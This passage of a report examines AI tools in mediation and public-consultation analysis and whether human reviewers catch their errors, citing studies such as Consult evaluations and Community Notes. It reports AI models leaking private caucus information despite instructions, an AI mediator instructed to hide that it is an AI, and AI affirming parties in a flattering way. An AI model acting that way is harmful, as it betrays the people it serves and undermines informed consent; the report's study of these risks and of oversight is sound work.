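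Suppose a trial would cost each side £6,000 that they couldn't recover. An AI mediator tells both that the builder has a 40% chance of winning the full £40,000 and will otherwise get nothing, so her claim is worth £16,000 on average. After costs, she should accept anything above £10,000, and the owner should pay anything up to £22,000. If the AI puts her chances at 70% instead, the range becomes £22,000 to £34,000, which meets the first range only at £22,000. If both parties believe the percentage, whoever supplies it has largely chosen the settlement, although both remain free to refuse.

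The sample prompts in the Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026) instruct the model not to assess the merits, predict outcomes or recommend terms. The guide also says AI can help prepare for "reality testing", in which a party compares a settlement with going to court. These positions are consistent if the model only supplies questions, such as how long a trial would take and who would pay for an expert on floors, and the party's lawyer estimates the odds. A builder who can't afford a lawyer might still be better off with an AI estimate than with none, but she could get it from a tool that works only for her, so that the mediator isn't telling both sides what to expect.

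### Intake and preparation

At intake, the mediator finds out what the dispute is about and whether mediation suits it. AI can summarise each side's statement, put events in order and draft a list of issues. The Singapore guide recommends wording an issue as "Whether the completion date was extended" rather than "Company A's wrongful delay", because the second version presents one side's account as fact before anybody has spoken.

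*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases skipped a proper preparatory conversation with each party. Bergen and Kraus built an AI interviewer on GPT-4o to hold these conversations and tested it on 38 students, who played a roommate in a dispute about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to professional mediators. Afterward, both groups had more trust in the mediator and more confidence in a good outcome. The AI also guessed the students' priorities more accurately than the professionals did.

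In Bergen and Kraus's study, 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. An AI that flatters both sides in private could therefore make them more stubborn in the joint session. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI challenged vague answers and asked how a roommate might see things. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%, below the professionals' rate. This doesn't show that anyone became more flexible, and the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant.

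The instructions also told the AI to introduce itself as the student's mediator and not to mention being an AI unless somebody asked. The students had agreed to take part in an experiment, but in a real dispute, withholding this information would undermine consent from the first message. The Singapore Mediation Centre offers mediators a statement they can use to tell parties about AI. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), written for mediators in the United Kingdom, goes further and asks for the client's consent.

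The human mediator should decide whether to mediate at all, because a frightened spouse may write a calm intake form. The Family Mediation Council asks mediators to consider whether a tool creates safeguarding risks. The mediator should also go through each AI summary with the party it describes, since Bergen and Kraus warn that summaries may misrepresent a party's interests.

### Private sessions

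In a caucus, AI can take notes and suggest questions. The main danger comes afterwards, when the mediator returns to the joint session.

Suppose the builder says privately that she would take £20,000 if paid before the end of the month. The owner has said in his own caucus that he could go up to £28,000. The mediator's AI assistant has the notes from both caucuses and the joint session, and the mediator asks it for a neutral summary to show both sides. It writes: "The parties remain apart on price. A payment of about £20,000 before the end of the month may offer a way forward."

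The owner now has little reason to offer £28,000, or even the £24,000 halfway between the two private limits. The summary doesn't name the builder, but he knows the figure didn't come from him. Most of the checks a careful mediator might make would miss this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | Pass: the builder did say she would accept this |
| Is the tone neutral? | Pass: it blames nobody |
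| Does it avoid naming who said what in private? | Pass: it names neither party |
| Does every figure and term appear in the joint record? | **Fail:** the £20,000 and the deadline appear only in the notes of the builder's caucus |

The last check takes the mediator a few minutes with the joint record open. Software can help by linking each sentence to its sources and blocking any sentence that relies on a caucus note, unless the party has released that note. In a consultation, such links are meant to show that a claim has a source, but in mediation they must also show that the reader is allowed to know it.

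Using a separate workspace for each caucus and another for the joint session is even safer, because a model can't repeat information it was never given. The Singapore guide tells mediators not to use one chat for several unrelated mediations, and the same reasoning applies to the two sides of one dispute.

The mediator has to clear the summary before either party sees it. Asking the parties to approve the text works well for a group statement, but it is a bad first check here. Although the builder would immediately spot her own concession, the draft might also contain one of the owner's, and showing her the draft would leak it.

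Models can reveal private information even when told to keep it secret. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models private notes about an employee and had them answer a question on that person's behalf in simulated workplace group chats. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 revealed something private in 49% of cases. The strictest instructions reduced this to 9%, but also reduced the share of answers that used the employee's relevant preferences from 82% to 66%. At a 9% leak rate, about one in eleven of a mediator's summaries would reveal something private, though mediating differs from speaking for one employee, and newer models may do better.

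*MAGPIE* (2025) is closer to mediation in one respect, because its AI agents needed the private information to complete their tasks. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it despite explicit instructions not to.

### Rewording hostile messages

Mediators often restate an angry remark so that the other side can understand its point. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) presents a chat platform that uses GPT-4 to do this. When the software finds an insulting word, it offers the sender a calmer version of the message. The sender can use that version, edit it or send the original.

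The published examples show how a calmer version of a message can change its meaning. One person wrote to a friend who owed $1,000, "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" The suggested version began the request with "As friends", although the sender had just ended the friendship. In another example, a man complained that he had told his neighbour about an overhanging tree on 3 April, and that it was still there on the 15th, so he cut it down. GPT-4 changed "I told you" to "I noticed", which obscured his claim that he had warned the neighbour, even though a warning could decide who was at fault.

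Letting the sender choose between the original message and the polite version is a good safeguard, but an upset person may click on the polite version without comparing them. The software could highlight any change to a date, an amount, a threat or a claim about who knew what. The mediator should also be able to see the original, with the sender's permission.

An AI mediator can also calm people by joining the conversation. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with an angry buyer, played by GPT-4o. Each dispute had an AI mediator that used two GPT-5 models, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, but it did not fall significantly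 after the human mediators' messages.

Another model's emotion scores matched people's moderately well for anger but not at all for fear. Less emotion isn't always better. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express their feelings freely. The café owner's anger about the floor may be the best clue that he cares more about an apology than about the last £2,000. The human mediator should decide when to let people express anger.

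### Proposing options

The separate workspaces protect the joint summary, but good options often depend on private information from both sides. If the builder needs money quickly and the owner wants the floor repaired before summer, somebody has to know both facts to suggest early payment in return for early repairs.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) reduce the danger by bringing in the AI after the parties have made a deal. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the group without the AI.

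The timing matters because a seller may charge more if the buyer admits before the sale that she is in a hurry. Yang and Nyarko argue that she can safely admit it once the price is fixed, since the original deal stands unless she agrees to change it. This is mostly right, but the seller could still demand something in return for a quick transfer. In the café dispute, the parties could agree on a price first and let the AI ask about payment dates and repairs afterwards.

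The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the new deals were better for both sides. The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 cases and mainly added practical terms, which are easy to accept. The comparison group also wasn't interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed.

In the jersey dispute, the AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. There was some evidence that it helped parties with different priorities find better deals, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Hale and Gratch think these frequent suggestions place the models closer to evaluative mediation. Proposing a trade-off is much milder than predicting a court's decision, but frequent proposals can still crowd out the parties' own ideas.

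A human mediator can ask the parties for their options first and treat the AI's as supplementary. Before using a private fact in a proposal, the mediator should ask the party who disclosed it for permission. An offer of payment "before the end of the month" could reveal the builder's problem as surely as the leaked summary did. Each side should also respond to the proposal in private, so that if the builder accepts and the owner refuses, the amount she accepted doesn't become her new starting price.

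### Writing the settlement

People often forget to write down terms other than the price. In the web domain experiment, only 8 of 83 agreements in the comparison group contained any other term, while every AI proposal did, usually a payment date or instructions for transferring the domain. A model can help similarly with the café by prompting the parties to specify who will repair the floor, by when, and what happens if the repair fails.

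The same thoroughness can add terms nobody discussed. A draft might include a standard clause in which the builder gives up all claims against the owner, including one for an unpaid bill on another job. She may sign it because it looks routine. The mediator should mark every clause that didn't come up in the talks and ask both parties to explain in their own words what they think it does. The Singapore Mediation Centre leaves the final check of the agreed terms to the mediator and recommends legal review where appropriate.

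### Comparisons with human mediators

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 50 short, invented disputes. The model and a human each chose a type of intervention, such as encouraging flexibility or suggesting a break. Both then wrote a message using the human's choice, so that only the writing differed. Raters who didn't know which message was the model's judged it at least as good as the human's in 84% of cases.

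Raters judged the model's choice of intervention as good as or better than the human's in 62% of cases, but its lead was small. They preferred the model's choice in 22 cases and the human's in 19, with nine ties, so the human's choice was as good or better in 56%. None of the writers or raters had training in mediation. In one dispute over an embarrassing photo, the human writer issued a ruling, telling the person who had posted it that keeping it online was illegal and that it had to come down. The model suggested posting a picture both people liked.

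Messages that raters like don't necessarily settle disputes. In the jersey experiment, talks failed in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were crowd workers, so the result doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 40 simulated disputes based on real ones. They kept only disputes that the simulated parties had failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator. Their main measure is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes. If the parties would reach 40% agreement alone and reach 60% with a mediator, the mediator has removed 20 of the 60 percentage points of disagreement, or a third.

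The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34% of the gap on average. The two models that responded fastest to a setback closed the least, which fits the earlier finding that language models tend to intervene too readily in discussions. Every model also did worse when both parties were hot-tempered. Yun and colleagues tested only the smaller models from OpenAI and Google, so the strongest current systems may do considerably better. An AI also played all the disputants, so no real money or jobs were at stake.

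Outside judges are also a poor guide to whether a mediation satisfied the parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found that an AI judge's ratings of satisfaction agreed only weakly with those of legal experts (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and that the experts agreed just as weakly with each other (0.34). An organiser should ask the parties themselves, and preferably ask again after they have lived with the agreement for a few months.

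### Commercial and consumer disputes

Professional bodies have begun to issue guidance, most of it voluntary. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) cover use by parties and their lawyers as well as by mediators. Slides published by UNCITRAL (2026) describe them as the first instrument dedicated to the subject. As of June 2026, no Canadian dispute-resolution body seemed to have AI guidelines specific to mediation, according to Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026).

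The Singapore Mediation Centre and the Family Mediation Council both expect mediators to check every AI output, protect confidential material and remain responsible for the judgement. The Centre bans putting confidential material into public AI tools, and the Council warns that many tools use what people type to train future versions.

Even a mediator who follows all of this may have problems with AI tools that the parties bring. The Civil Mediation Council, a British body, has published a mediator's account of uninvited AI in a session. A party's note-taking app could send the whole joint session to a company that nobody has vetted. Mediators should ask about such tools at the start and cover them in the written agreement to mediate.

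Some disputes now go to an AI for a decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Unlike a mediator, an arbitrator imposes a result. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains that both parties must opt in, the AI drafts the decision, and a trained human arbitrator can revise or reject the draft before signing it. The law firm Travers Smith notes that the reviewer may rely too heavily on the draft, a problem the next section examines.

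An AI's opinion may still be safer in this service than in a mediation, because the parties know they have asked for a decision and a named person is responsible for it. If an AI mediator tells the builder she has a 40% chance in court and she settles for £12,000, the estimate may have decided her case without anyone having taken responsibility for it.

### Online and workplace disputes

Online platforms handle many disputes too small to justify a lawyer. Westermann and colleagues report that on a platform for consumer disputes in Quebec, 45% of cases settle in direct negotiation between the parties and another 25% with a mediator. Most settlements therefore happen before a mediator joins. If such a platform automatically rewords the parties' messages, no professional will see most of the changes. An operator could have a mediator review a random sample, with the parties' permission, and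 give everyone a button that brings in a person.

Westermann and colleagues also consider letting the AI mediate alone when the sum in dispute is too small to justify paying a human mediator, but say the risks need careful study first. It seems reasonable to start with disputes such as a missing parcel, where both sides can walk away without much harm.

Workplace disputes look like a bad place to start using AI mediators. In simulations by Yun and colleagues, the models closed 41% of the gap on average in disputes over transactions but only 17% in disputes within organisations. The employer also usually chooses and pays for the software. An employee who complains about her manager needs to know whether the personnel department can read what she says in caucus, and a promise from the chatbot is not enough assurance. An outside mediator should control the records, and the contract with the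 supplier should deny the employer access to them.

### Peace mediation

The parties to peace talks are usually governments and armed groups, but millions of other people have to live with the agreement. Mediators can consult some of them through large online dialogues. On Remesh, a commercial platform, people answer a question in their own words and vote on a sample of one another's answers. The software estimates how much support each answer would have in each group. The United Nations has used Remesh in Yemen and Libya to hear from hundreds of people at a time.

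These dialogues are more like the public consultations described earlier than mediation, and taking part in them isn't consent to the peace agreement. If a mediator tells an armed group that 70% of the population would accept certain ceasefire terms, that estimate can also put pressure on the group, much as a prediction of what a court would award can. The group's negotiators should be able to see who took part, how many people voted on that answer, and how much of the 70% the software inferred.

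*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Remesh had to add support for several languages quickly to keep the joint phase on schedule. In such a process, two groups might approve the same statement after reading translations that differ on a word like "security" or "return", so bilingual people from both sides should compare the versions before the vote. Because the participants already worked for peace, their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would accept.

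A leak of confidential information in the café dispute might cost the builder a few thousand pounds, but in a war it could get someone arrested or killed. Removing names may not hide who wrote a comment if it mentions a village and a missing brother. Somebody who knows the conflict should read each comment before the mediator quotes it, and should be able to withhold it even if it is the best statement of what people want.

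## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many safeguards for these tools end with a person checking the output. For example, an official might approve a summary of a local plan before the council reads it, or a mediator might clear a draft before the parties see it. Human-in-the-loop review like this helps only if the reviewer notices the errors and has the power to correct them.

### The case for review

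Somebody has to answer for the summary if it has a named reviewer. A councillor who learns about the clinic too late can ask the official who approved the text what went wrong. The official may also know things that no comment mentions, such as that the clinic's other entrance has steps, and she can refuse to pass on a summary she doesn't trust.

Reviewers do catch mistakes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a British government tool that lists the themes in consultation responses and sorts every response into them. In four live exercises, officials read a sample of the responses and corrected the tool's list. About a tenth of the main themes on the final lists were ones the officials had added.

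*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes another government tool that had put all the characteristics protected by equality law, such as age and disability, under one theme. Scottish officials had it split into a separate theme for each. In the local plan, somebody would have to split "accessibility" in much the same way to separate out the clinic.

### A reviewer with a deadline

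Suppose the official gets the two-page summary on Thursday afternoon, and the council's papers go out on Friday. She has no time to reread 1,000 comments, so she checks only the sentences in the summary. They all read well, so she can't tell from the writing which claim is weak. None of them mentions the clinic, so she has no reason to look it up.

When the reviewer reads some of the comments, she already has the draft's headings in mind, so she takes a remark about getting to the doctor as another comment about accessibility. Even if she spots the problem, two managers may already have approved the text and she may have no authority to reopen it, though she will still be the person who signed it off.

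Older research on other tasks suggests that this is common. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. He adds that the policies can do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable, since an agency can always point to the human in charge. He therefore argues that agencies should have to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Much of his evidence concerns predictions about individuals, such as the risk scores judges see before deciding on bail, and reviewing a summary is a different task.

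Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is mildly encouraging for the clinic, because a local official who reads the right comment is probably better than the tool at seeing why it matters.

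In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. An official who edits an AI draft may likewise come to believe that the points it emphasises are the important ones, although she is editing other people's opinions and not her own.

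### How officials checked Consult

The British government has published unusually detailed figures on how people review an AI tool's output. Its Incubator for AI built the tool, called Consult, to analyse public consultations. The government runs around 600 of these a year. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then sorts every response into the approved themes.

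In the evaluations, reviewers saw one response at a time beside the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked. They changed any ticks they disagreed with and saved the result.

Makinson and colleagues tested this on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. The figures for the larger test come from its main phase, in which one reviewer checked each response.

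| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who checked the sorting | 6 | 125 across all phases |
| Median time per response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Responses where the reviewer changed nothing | 60% | 73% |
| Themes that reviewers added | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes that reviewers removed | 763 | 6,498 |
| Responses with a point that reviewers marked as outside the list | 14% | 4.5% |

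Nineteen seconds is short but not unreasonable. In the larger test, responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in about eight seconds. That leaves a few seconds to compare the response with every theme on the list. Reviewers also spent longer on longer responses, so they weren't just clicking through.

The evaluators summarised the agreement between Consult and the reviewers with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If the tool ticks only theme A for a response and a reviewer then ticks A and C, the tool's one choice was right but it found only half of the themes. The F1 score for that response is 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Consult averaged 0.76 in the Scottish test and 0.82 in the larger one.

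#### Agreement with a head start

In the larger test, two reviewers also independently checked each of 17,000 responses. The two reviewers ended up with identical themes 65% of the time, while Consult and a single reviewer matched 73% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that the reviewers' sorting was closer to Consult's than to each other's.

This design seems bound to have produced that result, because Consult's reviewers all started from its ticks. Suppose two editors each correct a quarter of the pages in the same manuscript. Each corrected copy matches the original on 75% of pages, but the two copies match each other on only about 56%, unless the editors happen to make the same corrections. The original therefore matches each copy more closely than the copies match each other, however good or bad it was.

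A separate set of responses, from a campaign website, shows how unstable such scores can be. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two groups of reviewers. In the second round, with one reviewer per response, it scored about 0.86. Officials may have improved the themes between rounds, or the second-round reviewers may have accepted more of what they saw, and the published scores are consistent with either explanation.

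A test is fairer if people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The Department for Transport tested its own tool both ways. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when people had sorted the responses without seeing its output, and 0.93 when they corrected its output. The Department names anchoring as a risk in the second design, but the gap doesn't measure anchoring alone, because the two tests also used different consultations and different kinds of reviewers. An organiser who reads a score like 0.93 should still check which design produced it.

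The tool still did fairly well in the blind tests. On eight questions that paid online workers had sorted, it agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other. On a ninth question, two of the Department's researchers agreed with each other more closely, at 0.77 after correcting for chance, than the tool agreed with the human sorting, at 0.60, though this rests on only 50 responses.

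#### Small themes in the Consult figures

Both evaluations of Consult present it as reassuring that the ranking of themes hardly changed after the reviewers' corrections. This makes sense for an official who mainly wants to know the most common concerns. But the larger evaluation left themes found in fewer than 5% of responses out of the ranking comparison. The clinic objection, which comes from 2% of residents, would fall below that cutoff, so the tool could miss every comment raising it without affecting the result.

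The Incubator is also reassured that Consult missed no common theme, because only 4.5% of responses made a point outside the list. That is probably right. In the local plan, however, 4.5% would be 45 comments, which could include all 20 objections about the clinic.

The Scottish reviewers applied the label "Other" 793 times to points that didn't fit the list, and Consult applied it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed Consult's label "No reason given" because they thought the person had given a clear reason.

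Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity or because they had forgotten a theme on the list, so not every use of it pointed to a missing theme. Looking back, they felt that most of the points had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. They advised other departments to trust the AI's themes more and edit them less. Another possible lesson is to keep the long list available during sorting, so that reviewers aren't limited to the condensed one.

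### How much checking people want

The Scottish reviewers wanted some human checking but hoped to avoid reading every response in future. Department for Transport staff have already gone further, requiring officials to review the themes but letting them choose whether to check the sorting.

Members of the public put more weight on checking. For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the British research foundation Nesta held 18 workshops where 144 people learned about Consult and discussed it. When participants could choose up to three of six safeguards, 85% chose human oversight. They wanted experienced staff to do the checking, and thought the share of responses checked should depend on how important the decision is. According to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, they also wanted more checking on sensitive and local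 issues, where the tool might miss something critical.

Overall, 60% of participants felt positive about the government using Consult, but only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk. Their support seems to depend partly on human checking. One participant liked "the human touch, the constant checking of it", but might feel differently knowing that the median check took 19 seconds.

In Nesta's study of Magic Notes, an AI tool for social workers, 89% of participants called human oversight necessary. Participants worried that social workers would come to rely on the tool and stop checking its summaries, so they asked for spot checks by managers.

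In response to the workshops on Consult, the Incubator said it was working on statistical methods to direct human review to where the risks are greatest. This could satisfy both the officials and the public, provided the methods can detect risks that nobody has listed.

### The chance of finding the clinic

Suppose the official reads 50 of the 1,000 comments, chosen at random, instead of the summary. The chance that the first of the 20 objections is not among them is 950/1,000. If it isn't, the chance for the second is 949/999, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a chance of about 0.35 that she reads none of the objections.

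| Comments read | Sees no objection | Sees exactly one | Sees two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 38% | 26% |
| 120 | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| 150 | 4% | 14% | 83% |

*Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

The last column matters because the official can easily dismiss one remark about a clinic as a personal problem, but a second suggests a pattern. With 50 comments, the official has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing that pattern.

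For a plan like this one, she could read every comment. A thousand short comments take a day or two, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend before closing a road. Reviewers of a consultation with 30,000 responses have to sample, and the sample is much more likely to miss a small group. If the same 20 people are the only ones who object, a random sample of 150 misses all of them 90% of the time.

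The row for 120 comments comes from a calculator that the Department for Transport built to work out how many responses officials should read. In its worked example, an official who reads 120 of 5,000 responses can be 95% confident of seeing all 15 main themes, if each appears in at least 5% of responses. The Department acknowledges that the result is sensitive to this assumption. An official who relied on the example would be unlikely to miss the parking complaints, but much more likely to miss the clinic.

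The Department's tool also produces a separate list of "golden insights", which are points that only a few people may have mentioned. In a consultation on driving tests with about 25,600 responses per question, the final lists had an average of 64 insights per question. The officials added none of their own, so the tool got a perfect score for completeness. But the officials could hardly have known what the list left out, because a point that five people made has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 120 responses.

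#### Choosing which comments to read

The official is much more likely to find an objector by reading 50 comments if she has some idea of who might lose out. Suppose 100 residents said they have difficulty walking, and half of the 20 objectors are among them. If she reads 25 comments from this group and 25 from everybody else, she misses all the objectors only about 4% of the time, which is as good as reading 150 at random.

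If her guess is wrong and the objectors are no more common in that group than elsewhere, she misses them 34% of the time with the same split, about as often as with a random 50. Groups worth trying include people who live on the street in question, people who wrote in another language, and the people at each discussion table.

She could also look for unusual comments by starting with those the summary covers worst. If 15 of the 20 objections are among the worst-covered 200, and she reads 50 of those 200 at random, she has only about a 1% chance of missing all 15. However, software may score "consider accessibility" as covering the clinic comments quite well. If none of them is among the 200, she won't find any of them there, so it would be sensible to spend part of the time on a random sample of all the comments as well.

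The AI's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions are wrong. The Department for Transport hoped to use it to show officials which decisions were doubtful, but the model's confidence was almost total for every decision tested, including those that human reviewers thought were wrong. Looking for vague themes can also miss errors. DSIT's *Consult*, the science and technology department's official record of the tool, calls for further analysis especially where themes are ambiguous, but a reviewer who hasn't read about the clinic wouldn't see that "Accessibility" is ambiguous.

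### Getting the objection back in

After finding one comment about the clinic, the official still has to get it into the summary. She first has to notice that the draft doesn't already cover it. Then she needs to find out how many people said it. One objection in a random sample of 50 is consistent with anywhere from one resident to about 100 having raised it, so she has to search all the comments for "clinic", "doctor" and "surgery" and read the results. Finally, she has to get the text changed and make sure the next person who shortens it doesn't remove the new sentence.

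A reviewer who reads a sample of 50 has a 65% chance of seeing at least one objection. If she recognises its importance half the time, and then succeeds in changing the summary half the time, she gets the clinic back into the summary only 16% of the time. The two 50% rates are invented, but even a good reviewer in a cooperative office would sometimes fail at each step.

In the Scottish test, reviewers couldn't edit the themes after signing them off. Makinson and colleagues say that this made officials afraid of getting the list wrong, and that the work did not get easier with practice. The restriction also meant that a reviewer who found a new point while sorting could only tick "Other". The point about the clinic would have been grouped there with miscellaneous remarks, which is slightly better than "No reason given" but would have done little for the residents.

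At first, the officials also had very little evidence to use when they approved the list, because they saw only three example responses for each theme. After they complained, they got ten. The examples were supposed to be representative, so those for "accessibility" would presumably have mentioned kerbs and lighting.

Checks can also find many errors without correcting most of them. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the United Kingdom, uses AI to summarise interviews with applicants. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed. Applicants are the most likely to notice an error, but although they may correct the record of their interview, they can't see the summary that the decision maker reads. The Home Office hasn't published the form its checkers used, so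 a failure could be anything from a minor slip to a missing part of an applicant's story.

### Better ways to review

The official could read her sample and write down the specific objections in it before opening the draft summary. She would then be comparing the draft with her own list instead of looking for faults in something that already seems finished. The evidence for this order is indirect and comes mainly from the experiments on anchoring and co-writing. The Incubator could easily test it by hiding Consult's ticks from half of its reviewers. Nesta's workshop material gave a similar check as an example of human oversight, in which an analyst assigns themes to a sample of responses and then compares them with the tool's.

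Comparing independent drafts can help an official find errors. If three models summarise the comments and only one mentions the clinic, the official has a specific discrepancy to check. Agreement among the three is less informative than it seems, particularly if they are one model run three times.

Agreement among AI agents may make a human reviewer overconfident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss factual statements and questions of value with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents argued against the participant. In another, one agent argued against the participant and the other two took the participant's side. On factual statements, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and they became confident sooner than people who faced one dissenter. On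 questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

This is not quite a test of agreement, because the participants who faced three opponents also heard more arguments against their view. None of the participants were reviewing summaries, either. Still, it would be safer to show the official where the drafts differ and leave out any message saying that all three agree.

Designers often hide disagreements between models that could show human reviewers where to look. The Department for Transport's tool assigns a theme to a response only if most of its models choose that theme. This improved accuracy on average, but it also hides cases where a single model chose a different theme. The Department suggests that future versions could use such disagreements to pick out responses for an expert to read.

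*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) reports that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. But the texts in the study were short enough for a person to read in full, and nobody can do that with 30,000 consultation responses. An AI critic may also miss the same point as the model that wrote the summary, for the same reason.

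The criticism is most useful if the official can check it quickly. She could ask for 20 specific objections that appear in the comments but not in the summary, each with a link. Reading 20 comments takes a few minutes, so a false alarm wastes little of her time.

One official who used the Department for Transport's tool wanted to know its limitations in order to watch for them. This is reasonable, but neither the Department nor the Incubator measured whether such warnings lead reviewers to catch more errors. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help reviewers decide which comments to open, so warnings should be specific, such as "Eighteen comments mention the clinic and the summary does not."

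Some warnings could even mislead officials. The Department gives them a margin of error for how common each theme is, calculated by repeatedly resampling the sorted responses. The margin shows how much the figure might vary with a different set of respondents. If the tool misfiles 11 clinic comments under accessibility, the margin won't reflect the mistake, but the official may think the uncertainty has been accounted for.

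An organiser can measure how well reviewers catch omissions by deliberately removing some points from a summary. Suppose the organiser removes ten objections, and an official reviewing the summary notices that four are missing. She also finds two genuine omissions. If she catches about 40% of what is missing, there were probably around five genuine omissions, and she missed about three of them. This estimate assumes that the planted omissions are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones. With only ten planted omissions, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the organiser should pool the results of several reviewers. The organiser must also put all ten objections back before the summary goes to the council.

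Airports use a version of this method, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. It keeps screeners alert when real weapons are very rare, and reviewers of AI summaries may need the same help as the models improve. Someone who has found nothing wrong in 50 summaries will probably skim the next one. Screeners look for an object in the picture, but the official has to notice that something is missing. The organiser should therefore plant omissions as well as false statements, and let her see the comments while she checks the summary.

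## A large test of AI drafting with human decision: Community Notes

On X (formerly Twitter), a crowd, rather than one official, reviews AI drafts. Volunteers write "Community Notes", short corrections that can appear beneath misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. AI accounts have also written notes since September 2025, but only people can rate notes, and their ratings determine which ones the public sees.

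Community Notes is probably the largest test so far of having AI draft and people decide. X publishes the notes and the ratings, so outside researchers can study them. People and AI accounts both write notes, so researchers can also compare the two, which they cannot do when a council uses a single summarising tool.

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, not who drafted it. They conclude that AI can safely write notes as long as a varied group of people has the final say. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

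### How the scoring works

A volunteer can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the software models each rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software calculates the values that best fit the ratings, without any data on who is on the left or the right. It gives similar leanings to people who rate the same notes in the same way, and these leanings closely match political views, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

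Suppose 80 left-leaning people (leaning −1) and 20 right-leaning people (leaning +1) rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict.

| | Average from the left | Average from the right | Overall average | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Note A's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.2 and a leaning of −0.5. The left-leaning raters' rating of 1 is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5, and the right-leaning raters' rating of 0 is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5. Most of the note's support comes from shared leaning, which doesn't count towards its score. Note B has a leaning of zero, so its 0.8 is 0.3 plus a helpfulness of 0.5.

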